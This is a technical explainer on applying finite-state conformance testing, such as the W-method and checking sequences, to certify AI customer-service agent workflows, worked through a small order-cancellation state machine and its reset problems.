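# Can complete finite-state conformance testing, such as the W-method, certify an AI agent's workflow?

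## Agent workflows as state machines, and what a certificate would claim

Conformance testing checks a system against an exact description of how it should behave. The tester sends inputs and compares the outputs with those in the description, without looking inside the system. The description is often a finite state machine, which has a finite set of states that the system can be in and defines the correct output and next state for each state and input. Engineers use such machines to describe communication protocols and the small computers inside cars and toys.

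Most testing only samples a system's behaviour. The W-method and its relatives produce a finite set of tests, and every wrong implementation that meets certain assumptions fails at least one of them. This guarantee would be valuable for AI agents because they now handle bookings, refunds and account changes, and their developers often draw the intended procedure as a state machine. Whether an agent can be certified this way depends on whether it meets the assumptions.

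### The agent and its loop

An agent is a language model together with its tools, prompts, memory and harness, which is the ordinary code that calls the model. When a customer writes to a shop to cancel an order, the harness adds the message to the standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to run a tool, such as a database lookup. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, describes this loop as common to coding agents such as Claude Code, general frameworks such as LangChain and personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

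The context, which is the text the model reads before each reply, grows during a session. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that an agent running in a loop keeps generating material that might matter at the next turn. Developers therefore have to prune or summarise the context before it exceeds the model's limit.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent workflow using three parts: a set of states S, a function p that turns the current state into a prompt, and a function h that takes the current state and the model's reply and returns the next state or halts. Both functions are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from sampling the model's reply. The definition does not require S to be finite. If the state includes the conversation so far, as it does in a chat agent, S contains a different state for every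 possible conversation.

### Why developers draw state machines

A workflow is the order of steps that the agent should follow. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, is typical. The agent must authenticate the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before any action that changes the database, it must list the action's details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer.

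The simplest way to build such an agent is to put the policy in the prompt and rely on the model to work out at every turn which step of the procedure it has reached. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) shows why this goes wrong. If εₖ is the chance of breaking a rule at step k, given that all earlier steps were correct, then the chance of at least one breach in K steps is 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_K). At 2% a step, the chance of a breach over twenty steps is about 33%.

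A state machine in the harness takes some of those decisions away from the model. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this. On a set of database-query tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 50.68% of the time when it chose every step itself and 63.73% when a hand-drawn machine chose the stage, at roughly a fifth of the cost. HEXIS (WorldBuilder013 and Li) automatically compiles a written instruction document into a machine that the harness then executes. Across four benchmarks and four models, the compiled machines beat the plain document in 15 of 16 settings, by 16.2 percentage points on average. When the model was given the same machine as a prompt, with no code to enforce it, success fell by 16.8 points and compliance by 28.0, so almost all of the benefit came from enforcing the machine.

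Other developers derive the state machine from an agent's observed behavior. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact machines from logs of agent runs and uses them to predict failures and stop bad runs early. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from the chat alone and uses them to decide where to test the agent.

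A box in one of these diagrams is rarely the agent's whole state. Wu and colleagues define a state as essentially "an abstraction of the context history", and their rule for choosing the next state may read that entire history, which is made up of messages from an infinite set. Conformance testing needs a machine whose next state depends only on the current state and one input from a finite list. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) brings an engineering agent somewhat closer to this. Its harness moves between named states such as GENERATION and VERIFICATION, and it rebuilds the context from a compact record between steps of the plan, although the model can still fetch older material on demand.

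### A cancellation agent, written as a Mealy machine

The usual formal model is the Mealy machine, a finite state machine that produces an output and moves to the next state for each input. Following Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, it consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ and an output function λ. For a state q and an input a, δ(q, a) is the next state and λ(q, a) is the output. Some real software can be modelled this way at a manageable size. Vaandrager and Melse cite a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which manages internet connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs.

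The running example is a much smaller machine that describes an agent for cancelling orders, based on a simplified version of the retail policy in *τ²-Bench*. The agent starts in state U, where the caller is unidentified. In V it has verified the caller, and in P a cancellation is awaiting confirmation. The caller can identify themselves (i), ask to cancel (c), say yes (y) or log out (x). Each table cell gives the output and then the next state.

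| State | i (identifies) | c (asks to cancel) | y (says yes) | x (logs out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (caller unidentified) | verified → V | ask-ID → U | nothing-pending → U | goodbye → U |
| V (verified) | verified → V | ask-confirm → P | nothing-pending → V | goodbye → U |
| P (cancellation awaiting confirmation) | verified → V | ask-confirm → P | cancelled → V | goodbye → U |

In an ordinary session, the inputs i, c, y produce the outputs verified, ask-confirm, cancelled. A caller who skips the identity check and sends c, y gets ask-ID, nothing-pending. Identifying again in state P leads back to V and drops the pending request, so someone who has just taken over the session cannot confirm the cancellation with a stray "yes".

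The table is the specification, the known machine that defines what should happen. The implementation is the real agent, treated as a black box. Mathur's *Test Generation from Finite State Models* (2006), a textbook chapter, warns against confusing the state machine, which is the source of the tests, with the implementation, which is the thing under test.

Two machines are equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they give the same outputs on every input sequence, even if they differ internally. An implementation that keeps two copies of state V, one for callers who gave an email address and one for callers who gave a name and zip code, is still equivalent to the table if both copies always lead to the same outputs. A machine is minimal if no two of its states are equivalent. The cancellation machine is minimal because the input c produces ask-ID in U but ask-confirm in V and P,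 and the input y distinguishes V from P by producing cancelled only in P.

An implementation can depart from the table at a single transition in two ways. An output fault is a wrong output. Lin and colleagues found a real one in a retail agent: their tester asked to cancel a pending order and gave a reason, and the agent cancelled the $360.55 order before asking for confirmation. In the table's terms, c in state V produced cancelled where the specification has ask-confirm. (This assumes that the output labels record what happened in the database as well as what appeared in the chat.)

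A transfer fault is a move to the wrong next state, and it is harder to catch because the output at that moment is correct. Suppose that logging out from V produces goodbye but leaves the agent in V. The sequence i, x produces the correct outputs, so the fault appears only when the next caller asks to cancel. The sequence i, x, c should end in ask-ID, but this agent outputs ask-confirm to a caller it has not verified.

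### What a complete suite guarantees

In this theory, a test is an input sequence. The implementation passes a test if every output matches the specification's. A test suite is a finite set of tests.

No finite suite can expose every possible wrong implementation. Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has N inputs, some faulty machine matches the specification for the first N inputs and departs from it only afterwards, so it passes every test. For example, the cancellation agent's harness might work correctly for 200 messages and then lose its record of whether it has verified the caller. A suite whose longest test has 200 messages would miss this fault.

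The tester therefore assumes that the implementation belongs to some set of possible machines, called a fault domain. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in that domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the specification. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) splits completeness into two properties: a sound suite never fails a correct implementation, and an exhaustive suite always fails an incorrect one. When correct means equivalent to the specification, every suite is sound because an equivalent machine gives the right outputs on any test, so the difficulty is in making the suite exhaustive.

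The classic fault domain contains all machines with the same inputs and outputs as the specification and at most m states. This bound guarantees that a complete suite exists, because two inequivalent machines with n and m states always disagree on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs. For the three-state table and implementations of at most three states, it is enough to run all 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five inputs. The W-method gets the same guarantee from far fewer tests. By the same inequality, an agent that first goes wrong at the 201st input must have at least 199 states, so any smaller bound excludes it.

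A certificate based on a complete suite has this form:

> If the implementation lies in this fault domain and passed these tests, it behaves as specified on every input sequence.

The conclusion covers infinitely many sessions, nearly all of which no tester ever ran, and it involves no probability. But it holds only if the implementation passed the suite and lies in the fault domain, and testing establishes only the first condition. Evidence for the second has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how its builders made it, because an implementation with 300 states can pass a suite designed for three states and still be wrong. One mismatch, however, proves that the agent does not conform, whatever the fault domain, if the agent is deterministic and the tester labelled its outputs correctly.

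The words "as specified" also limit the conclusion. The *τ²-Bench* retail policy requires the agent to refuse requests about another customer's orders. The cancellation table has no input for such a request, so a certificate against the table would not establish whether the agent refuses it.

### How this differs from a benchmark score

Developers normally measure agents by their success rate on a collection of tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) is a recent and fairly strict example, with 555 customer-management tasks. An agent succeeds at a task only if it satisfies every check declared for that task, on matters such as the agent's actions, their order and the records it must leave alone. Sixteen systems scored between 64.32% and 83.60%. Such a score can be used to estimate how a system would do on similar tasks, but even a score of 100% would not establish what the system will do in any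 particular conversation outside the collection.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that an average also hides the pattern of failure. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks gets the same score as one that fails at random a fifth of the time. Conformance testing suits the first agent, because a fault that appears every time needs only one well-chosen test. Real agents behave more like the second. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials per task because outputs vary between runs, and calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has only about a 42% chance of passing three in a row.

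The two methods also score results differently. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded every database write in 2,160 customer-service episodes and scored each episode in several ways. A language model judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time. In eleven episodes the agent made a forbidden write, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A simple rule that compared whether a write was expected with whether one occurred flagged all eleven. A conformance test works like the simple rule because the table fixes the right output in advance, which also makes the test rigid. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and a conformance test would have failed it too.

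For an agent, the certificate depends on four assumptions. First, the tester can return the agent to its initial state before every test. Lin and colleagues also assume this when they allow their tester only two operations, starting a fresh session and sending a message. Second, the implementation has no more states than a limit the tester can name in advance. Third, a finite set of labels, like the table's four inputs and six outputs, covers everything a caller might send and everything the agent might do in response. Fourth, the agent is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same state always produce the same outputs.

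## How the W-method builds a complete test suite

The W-method is the oldest general method for building a complete test suite, and most later methods modify it. Vasilevskii published it in 1973 and Chow in 1978, independently of each other according to Vaandrager and Melse. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to nondeterministic machines and to machines whose transitions carry numerical weights.

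*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) restricts the method to a program's "control structure", the order in which the program carries out its operations as inputs arrive. For the cancellation agent, the method can therefore check that a cancellation goes ahead only after a "yes", but not that the database code cancels the right order. Counters and stored values can affect the order of operations only if they are small enough to become part of the state. If the shop locked a session after three failed identification attempts, a designer could turn the count into a few more states, which Chow calls unfolding. A rule that depended on the exact price of the order would need far too many states.

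Chow, at Bell Laboratories, was checking paper designs, not programs that were already running. The tests came from a design that might contain mistakes, and a person worked out the correct responses from a prose specification. The design was therefore the known machine, and the unknown one was correct. The theorem holds whichever machine is wrong, because it only compares a known machine with an unknown one.

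Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs, each time assuming no extra states. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which exposed four output faults and four transfer faults. A process controller with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, one of which exposed a subtle fault that a suite covering every pair of consecutive transitions could miss. The last design, for telephone switching, depended on several yes-or-no variables. Chow had to split it into modules and simplify the larger one to 11 states and five inputs before applying the method. By publication, Chow had checked only a few of the 135 tests.

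### The three parts of a test

Each test has three parts. It starts with a sequence from the state cover A, which brings the machine to a chosen state. Up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs follow, where k is the number of extra states that the implementation may have beyond the specification's n. The test ends with a sequence from the characterisation set W, which helps to identify the state that the machine has reached. The whole suite is

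T = A · I^(≤k+1) · W

The dot joins every sequence on its left to every sequence on its right, and I^(≤k+1) contains all input sequences of length 0 to k + 1. In the example, icxc means the tester opens a fresh session, identifies, asks to cancel, logs out and asks to cancel again.

A state cover is a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the specification. Chow's procedure finds one by building a tree from the initial state, U. From U, the input i leads to a new state, V, while c, y and x lead back to U, so those three branches stop. From V, only c leads to a new state, P. All four inputs from P lead to states already in the tree, so the tree is complete. The sequences that first reached U, V and P form the state cover A = {ε, i, ic}, where ε is the empty sequence, which leaves the machine in U.

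A characterisation set, W, contains at least one input sequence for every pair of states that makes the two produce different outputs. Gargantini's *Conformance Testing* builds W by starting with all the states in one group. The tester picks two states from the same group, finds a sequence that separates them, and splits every group according to the outputs, repeating this until each state is in its own group. In the example, this takes two rounds, with c and then y, so W = {c, y}. Every round creates at least one new group, so a specification with n states needs at most n − 1 sequences. The specification has to be minimal, because no sequence separates two equivalent states.

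Each state now has its own pair of outputs for c and y:

- In U they are ask-ID and nothing-pending.
- In V they are ask-confirm and nothing-pending.
- In P they are ask-confirm and cancelled.

The tester needs W only because a black box does not show its state. Gargantini starts with an easier case, in which a reliable status command reports the machine's current state. The tester could then run that command once after each transition instead of using W. An agent's harness may well log the name of the current stage, but this identifies the agent's whole state only if nothing else, such as the wording of the context, affects what the agent does next.

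For k = 0, the middle part of a test is at most one input. The table shows the tests for each of the 12 transitions. Each row gives the transition's starting state and the sequence that reaches that state, and each column gives the input.

| Start | i | c | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, by ε | within longer tests | cc, cy | yc, yy | xc, xy |
| V, by i | iic, iiy | within longer tests | iyc, iyy | ixc, ixy |
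| P, by ic | icic, iciy | iccc, iccy | icyc, icyy | icxc, icxy |

The formula yields 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 sequences. Four are duplicates, and another six are prefixes of longer tests, which already show their outputs. The remaining 20 tests, listed in the table, contain 62 inputs in total and replace the 1,024 sequences of five inputs.

### Faults that only the last input reveals

Suppose the agent asks the customer to confirm but fails to record that a cancellation is pending. In the table's terms, c in V correctly produces ask-confirm but leaves the agent in V. The sequence ic exercises this transition but doesn't reveal the fault, because both outputs are correct. The sequence icy adds a "yes", and the faulty agent then outputs nothing-pending where the specification requires cancelled. The suite runs icy as the first three inputs of icyc and icyy.

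This fault is fairly easy to catch, because any suite that tries y in P has to go through the faulty transition to get there. Most transfer faults are harder to catch. Suppose a suite has 12 tests, one per transition, and each stops as soon as the agent has produced that transition's output. If identifying again in P produces the output verified but leaves the agent in P, with the request still pending, all 12 tests pass. The W-method's test iciy fails, because the agent's last output is cancelled instead of the specified nothing-pending.

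Each of the 12 transitions has two wrong destinations, so there are 24 ways to misdirect a single transition. The 12 short tests catch only four of these, the ones that misdirect i in U or c in V, because the tests use those two transitions to reach the other states. The W-method's 20 tests catch all 24, along with every combination of wrong destinations and wrong outputs that changes the agent's behaviour.

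*Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines* (Soucha, 2019) gives an even smaller example, a turnstile that a coin unlocks. In the faulty version, a second coin locks it again. This version passes three tests (push; coin, coin; coin, push) that together cover every transition. The fault appears only if the tester pushes the bar after the second coin.

### Why passing the suite proves equivalence

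The proof shows that if an implementation has at most n + k states and passes every test, its outputs match the specification's on all input sequences.

The suite includes each sequence in A followed by each sequence in W. The implementation responded to c and y as the specification does in U after ε, as in V after i, and as in P after ic. These are three different pairs of outputs, so the implementation was in three different states. In general, A reaches at least n different states of the implementation, which leaves at most k others.

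We can find the other states by starting with the states that A reaches and repeatedly adding every state one input away. Each round adds at least one new state until no input leads out of the set. Because the set includes the initial state, it then contains every state the implementation can enter. There are at most k states to add, so this takes at most k rounds. A followed by every sequence of up to k inputs therefore visits every reachable state.

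Each of these states has a counterpart in the specification. Let σ be a sequence from A followed by up to k inputs. The suite contains σ followed by every sequence of W, and the implementation passed, so the state it reaches after σ responds to W just like the state the specification reaches after σ. No other state of the specification responds that way, because W distinguishes every two of its states. Several states of the implementation may share a counterpart, such as two copies of V that behave identically.

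The remaining input in the middle part checks the transitions. Let q be any state of the implementation, s its counterpart in the specification, σ a sequence that reaches q as above, and a any input. The suite contains σ, then a, then each sequence of W. A pass shows that a produces the same output from q and s, and that the two next states respond to W in the same way, so they are also counterparts.

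The two initial states are counterparts because ε is in A. From any pair of counterparts, every input produces the same output in both machines and leads to another pair of counterparts. The outputs therefore agree at every step, so the two machines are equivalent, even on sequences much longer than any test.

The argument that the middle inputs reach all the remaining states comes from *Test selection based on finite state models*, by Fujiwara, Bochmann and colleagues. Chow's original proof leads to the same tests but uses the middle inputs differently. It puts up to k of them before each sequence in W and shows that the longer sequences distinguish every two states of the implementation, once equivalent states have been merged.

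### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof uses the state bound only once, to conclude that k rounds are enough to reach every state. Without the bound, the implementation could have states that no test visits, and the tests would provide no evidence about them.

The suite for k = 0 can miss a fault in an agent with just one extra state. Suppose logging out leads to a new state U′ instead of U. U′ behaves like U, except that a request to cancel produces ask-ID and moves the agent to V. The next caller can ask to cancel, ignore the request for identification, ask again and get the confirmation question. This agent passes all 20 tests, because those that log out send only one input afterwards. The suite for k = 1 contains xcc, which fails at its last input.

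Determinism lets the tester combine evidence from separate runs. To identify the state after icx, the tester runs icxc once and icxy once, and attributes both final outputs to the same state. If icx could lead to different states in the two runs, the pair of outputs might not match either state. The proof also assumes that a transition that was correct in a test will be correct every time it occurs.

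The reset is necessary because sending c may change the state, so the tester has to start again and repeat icx before sending y. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that this reset is unnecessary if W contains only one sequence, which makes it possible to test some machines without resets. The W-method does not test whether the reset works. If a fresh session sometimes kept data from the previous one, some tests meant to start in U would start in a different state.

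The proof also requires testing every input in every state. This is possible only if the set of inputs is finite and the implementation responds to each one in every state.

### The cost of extra states

For the cancellation agent, A has 3 sequences, W has 2 and the middle set has (4^(k+2) − 1)/3, so the formula gives 2(4^(k+2) − 1) tests. After the tester drops duplicates and tests that are only the beginning of longer ones, 5 × 4^(k+1) remain.

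| Extra states (k) | Sequences in the formula | Tests to run | Inputs to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 62 |
| 1 | 126 | 80 | 328 |
| 2 | 510 | 320 | 1,632 |
| 5 | 32,766 | 20,480 | 165,888 |
| 10 | 33,554,430 | 20,971,520 | 274,726,912 |

If an agent took two seconds over each reply, the suite for k = 0 would take about two minutes, the suite for k = 5 nearly four days, and the suite for k = 10 more than 17 years. Parallel sessions would shorten the wait, but the suite for k = 10 would still require paying for 275 million replies. These figures assume that one run of each test is enough, which is true only of a deterministic agent.

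*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) puts the number of tests for a general specification on the order of n² × |I|^(k+1), where |I| is the number of inputs. One factor of n comes from A and the other from W. Because the number of tests grows only with the square of n, larger specifications are still practical to test. With no extra states, the total length of the suite grows at most as |I| × n³, and Yannakakis (2006) adds that some machines need a suite that long.

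Each extra state multiplies the size of the suite by the number of inputs. For the FreeBSD TCP model, which has 55 states and 13 inputs, the formula would give 770 sequences for k = 0 and 1.7 million for k = 3, even if W needed only one sequence. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that testers assume no extra states in most practical applications.

### Shorter suites with the Wp and HSI methods

The W-method applies all of W after every transition, which is often more than necessary. If the specification's next state is U, the output ask-ID in response to c already rules out V and P, so y is unnecessary. Fujiwara and colleagues based the Wp-method ("partial W") on this observation. It gives each state its own identification set, a subset of W that distinguishes that state from every other state. In the example, these sets are {c} for U, {c, y} for V and {y} for P.

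A tester cannot rely on these smaller sets from the start. In the specification, only U responds to c with ask-ID, but a faulty implementation might have another state that does so and responds differently from U to y. The Wp-method therefore works in two phases. In the first, the tester applies all of W after each sequence made up of a member of A followed by up to k inputs. As in the proof above, this visits every state of the implementation and shows that each one responds to W like some state of the specification. After that, a response of ask-ID to c identifies a counterpart of U. In the second phase, the tester checks the remaining transitions with the smaller sets.

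For k = 0, this removes cy, yy, xy, ixy, icxy and iccc from the cancellation suite and leaves 14 tests with 45 inputs in total. The first phase adds no tests here, because each of its tests is a prefix of a test in the second phase.

The HSI-method does not use the whole of W in either phase. It uses harmonised state identifiers, which are sets of input sequences chosen so that the sets for any two states share a sequence that separates those states. The Wp-method's sets do not meet this condition. The set for U contains only c and the set for P only y, so a tester who used only these sets would never compare the two states' responses to the same input. Adding c to the set for P meets the condition and gives a suite of 15 tests. In Soucha's comparison of the formulas, W, Wp and HSI all begin with A followed by up to k + 1 arbitrary inputs, and differ only in what comes after. Vaandrager and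 Melse have since proved that the Wp and HSI suites also detect faults in many implementations that exceed the state bound.

For k = 10, the Wp-method cuts the cancellation suite by almost a third, from 21.0 million tests to 14.4 million. Allowing one more extra state would multiply either number by four. Larrauri and Bloem call the arbitrary inputs in the middle of the tests "unavoidable", and add that no later method improves on the W-method in the worst case.

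Combination locks, an example that Vaandrager and Melse credit to Moore, show why. Each lock is an agent that behaves as specified unless it receives its secret sequence of k + 1 inputs starting in U, in which case its last output is wrong. It needs only k extra states, to track how much of the secret it has received. There are 4^(k+1) possible secrets, and a single input can complete at most one of them, so a suite that catches every lock must contain at least 4^(k+1) inputs. For k = 10 that is about 4.2 million, however efficiently the tester identifies states. A tester can get below this number only by ruling out some of the locks in advance, using knowledge of how the agent works inside.

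## Checking sequences and the need to reset the agent

The W-method restarts the agent before every test, so the cancellation agent needs 20 restarts even with no extra states. A checking sequence needs no restarts because it is a single long input sequence that is a complete test by itself. Lee and Yannakakis, whose survey is also titled *Conformance Testing*, credit Moore with posing the problem in 1956 and Hennie with a partial answer in 1964.

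Hennie's answer works best for a machine with a distinguishing sequence, which is one input sequence whose outputs differ for every state. The cancellation agent has one, yc ("yes", then a request to cancel):

- From U, it produces nothing-pending, ask-ID and leaves the agent in U.
- From V, it produces nothing-pending, ask-confirm and leaves the agent in P.
- From P, it produces cancelled, ask-confirm and leaves the agent in P.

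The reverse order, cy, does not distinguish V from P. From either state, the agent responds to c with ask-confirm and moves to P, then responds to y with cancelled. Once it has moved to P, no later input can reveal which state it started in.

Hennie's experiment has two parts. In the first, the tester leads the agent through all its states and sends yc in each. If the implementation has at most three states and gives all three responses, each state must give a different one, so yc distinguishes the implementation's states too (Hierons and Ural, *Generating a Checking Sequence with a minimum number of reset transitions*). In the second part, the tester tries each transition from a known state, then sends yc to find out which state it led to.

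### A checking sequence for the cancellation agent

The tester sends the 41 inputs below in one continuous run, from top to bottom. Every row ends with the two inputs yc, whose outputs identify the agent's state just before them. The second column gives that state.

| Inputs | State identified | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| yc | U | the agent started in U |
| yc | U | yc leads from U to U |
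| i yc | V | i leads from U to V |
| yc | P | yc leads from V to P |
| yc | P | yc leads from P to P |
| x yc | U | x leads from P to U |
| x yc | U | x leads from U to U |
| y yc | U | y leads from U to U, and so does c |
| i x yc | U | x leads from V to U |
| i i yc | V | i leads from V to V |
| i yc | V | i leads from P to V |
| c yc | P | c leads from P to P |
| y yc | V | y leads from P to V |
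| i y yc | V | y leads from V to V, and c from V to P |

The first five rows are the first part of the experiment. The conclusions in these rows hold only once the tester has seen all three responses, which happens in the fourth row.

The eleventh row, for example, tests whether identifying again in P drops the pending request. The tenth row ended with yc sent in V, and the fourth row showed that yc leads from V to P, so the agent is now in P. The tester sends i and sees verified, then sends yc and sees nothing-pending, ask-confirm, which only V produces. An agent that kept the request would have produced cancelled.

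This reasoning relies on the rule that if the same inputs and outputs occur twice from the same state, they end in the same state both times. *Optimizing the Length of Checking Sequences*, by Hierons and Ural, states this rule formally. The rule also covers two transitions that have no row of their own, c in U and c in V. Once the tester knows that y leaves the agent in U, the c in every yc sent from U must have started in U, and the second row shows where it ended. The same argument applies to c in V.

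The W-method's suite for this agent has 62 inputs, so the checking sequence is shorter and continuous. Gargantini's more mechanical method approaches every transition afresh and needs 82 inputs for this agent.

The basic method has five requirements:

- The specification is minimal.
- It defines a response to every input in every state.
- It is strongly connected, meaning that some input sequence leads from any state to any other.
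- The implementation accepts the same inputs and does not change during the experiment.
- It has no more states than the specification.

The last requirement matters as much here as it did for the W-method. The agent in the earlier example, which has one extra state, U′, that it enters on logging out, gives the correct output for all 41 inputs. Its fault appears only if the next caller's first message is a request to cancel, but in this sequence a "yes" follows every logout and returns the agent to U.

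### When a distinguishing sequence exists

Many minimal machines have no distinguishing sequence. If an input takes two states to the same next state with the same output, no later input can tell which one the machine started in, which is also why cy was ruled out. In the cancellation machine, i and x merge all three states in this way and c merges V and P, so a distinguishing sequence has to start with y. Suppose the designer made a stray "yes" in V log the caller out while still producing nothing-pending. Then y would merge U and V, so every possible first input would merge some pair and no distinguishing sequence would exist. The W-method would still work, with the same W = {c, y}, because it allows a restart between c and y.

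A distinguishing sequence is either preset, meaning it is fixed in advance, like yc, or adaptive, meaning each input may depend on the outputs so far. For the cancellation agent, an adaptive tester could send y and stop if the output is cancelled, since only P produces that output. Otherwise, the tester would send c to separate U from V.

Adaptive sequences are much easier to find than preset ones. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, proved that deciding whether a machine has a preset sequence is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast general method would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known ones. They also showed that for some machines even the shortest preset sequence has exponential length. For adaptive sequences, they gave a polynomial-time algorithm. Hierons and Türker, in *Incomplete Distinguishing Sequences for Finite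 State Machines*, report that if a machine with n states has an adaptive sequence, it has one of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs, which is 1,485 for a machine with 55 states.

Hennie also had a method for machines with no distinguishing sequence. It shows that one state gives the right response to each sequence in W, even though the tester cannot return to that state after the first sequence to try the second. In the cancellation agent, the tester wants a state that responds to both c and y as V does. From V, the inputs ci should lead to P and back to V. The tester sends ci three times and sees ask-confirm, verified each time. That gives four points, one before the first ci and one after each ci, but the agent has only three states. Its state after the third ci must therefore be the same as at one of the earlier points, and at each of those it responded to c with ask-confirm. It would do so again,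 so the tester can skip c and send y.

Checking sequences built this way can be long. Gargantini shows that each additional sequence in W multiplies the length by roughly the number of states. Lee and Yannakakis avoid this growth by choosing at random which sequence from W to try at each visit to a state. The result has polynomial length and is a checking sequence with high probability. This probability is over the tester's random choices, so it doesn't depend on which faults are likely.

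A designer can instead change the machine. In *Easily Testable Sequential Machines with Extra Inputs* (1975), Fujiwara (not the Fujiwara of the Wp-method), Nagao and colleagues number the states in binary and add two inputs. Each input makes the machine output the last digit of the current state's number and shift the other digits one place to the right. One input then puts a 0 at the front, and the other puts a 1. If the cancellation agent had a spare fourth state, applying two such inputs in a row would read out its current state and replace it with any other. A harness could easily offer test commands like these for its own record of the current stage, but they would not reveal or replace what the model has read in its context.

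### What a fresh session leaves behind

Hierons and Ural call a reset reliable if the tester knows that it takes the implementation from any state to its initial state. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of what happened in the session, from the outcome, such as whether a reservation now exists in the database. Opening a new session, the obvious way to reset an agent, clears the transcript from the model's context but leaves the outcome in place.

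This is enough to invalidate the W-method's suite for the cancellation agent. Three of its 20 tests, iccy, icyc and icyy, cancel an order. If the test account holds a single order and the tester only opens new sessions, the first of these tests cancels it. In the next test that asks to cancel after identifying, a correct agent replies that there is nothing to cancel, and the tester records a fault. The table is correct only if the customer always has another order to cancel.

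Deleting an agent's stored memory before each test can hide a real fault. Suppose the agent keeps notes between sessions and writes "customer verified" after a caller identifies themselves. In the next session, the model reads the note and skips the identity check. If the tester deletes the notes before every test, the agent passes, but the fault will still occur with customers, because their notes are kept between sessions. The certificate would apply only to an agent that starts every session with an empty memory.

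The tester cannot undo some effects, such as an email already sent to a customer. Others are delayed. If the agent schedules a refund and the session ends before the payment system processes it, the refund may change the account during the next test. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) examines published benchmarks for such gaps and finds one benchmark whose paper gives no general rule for settling pending actions before scoring.

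### Testing without resets

A checking sequence never restarts the agent, but it has trouble with the same side effects. The 41 inputs above cancel four orders and end with a fifth awaiting confirmation, so the account needs at least five orders. If the specification counted the remaining orders, it would no longer be strongly connected, because none of the four inputs brings a cancelled order back. Hierons notes in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets* that testing such a machine may require resets. The same irreversible actions also make the agent hard to reset.

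The context causes a different problem because, in many agents, the harness only adds to it, so the agent never returns to an earlier configuration. After the third logout, the context contains everything from the first two sessions, including the names of verified callers. The tester's conclusion that the agent is "back in U" can therefore mean only that the agent will respond from now on as it would have done from the start.

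This reading is consistent with the theory, because equivalent states count as one. But the tester now has to assume that every context the agent could reach falls into one of at most three groups, with all the contexts in a group leading to the same outputs forever after. The argument for yc depends on this assumption, and so does the argument that sends ci three times, since no context ever occurs twice. The right response to yc after the third logout is evidence that the context belongs with U, but it is proof only if the tester already knows that there are no more than three groups.

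Long sequences can also exceed the model's context limit. A specification with 55 states and 13 inputs has 715 transitions. At ten inputs per transition and 300 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, its checking sequence would fill about 2.1 million tokens. If the model could read one million, the harness would have to prune or summarise the context at least twice. A summary might omit that a cancellation is pending, or that the last caller has logged out. The agent would then respond differently, but the tester would still be drawing conclusions about it from what yc did at the start of the run.

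Short tests never reach the limit, so they also miss any fault in the summarising. Gargantini similarly advises against methods with resets, because faults in extra states tend to appear only after long input sequences, and a reset may stop the implementation from reaching those states. For agents, a long run is well worth doing to search for faults, even where it cannot serve as a proof.

A continuous run also doesn't remove the need for a claim about resets. Yannakakis explains in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that, without relying on a reset, a pass can establish that the implementation is equivalent to the specification and is in a known state at the end of the test. For the cancellation agent, that state is P, in a conversation 41 messages long. The next customer, however, opens a new session, and the certificate applies to them only if that session starts in U.

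### What the test environment must restore

The W-method's reset works only if everything that can affect the agent's later outputs is the same at the start of every test. Starting a new session with the same prompts resets the context. Anything else that an earlier test can change must be handled separately.

| What carries over | Effect on the next test | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory and files | the agent skips a check because of an old note | copy back a saved version |
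| Database | the order is already cancelled | reload the starting data |
| Emails, payments and scheduled jobs | a late refund changes the account | use stand-in services and empty their queues |
| Cached tool results | a lookup returns the order's old status | clear the cache |
| Running programs | a process from the last test edits a file | restart from a saved image of the machine |

How much a tester has to reset depends on the agent's tools. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check that nothing carries over between runs, and one benchmark passes it by reinitialising its database. That benchmark gives agents no file system access and uses no external services, so there is little else to restore. The cancellation agent could be tested in much the same way if it kept no memory.

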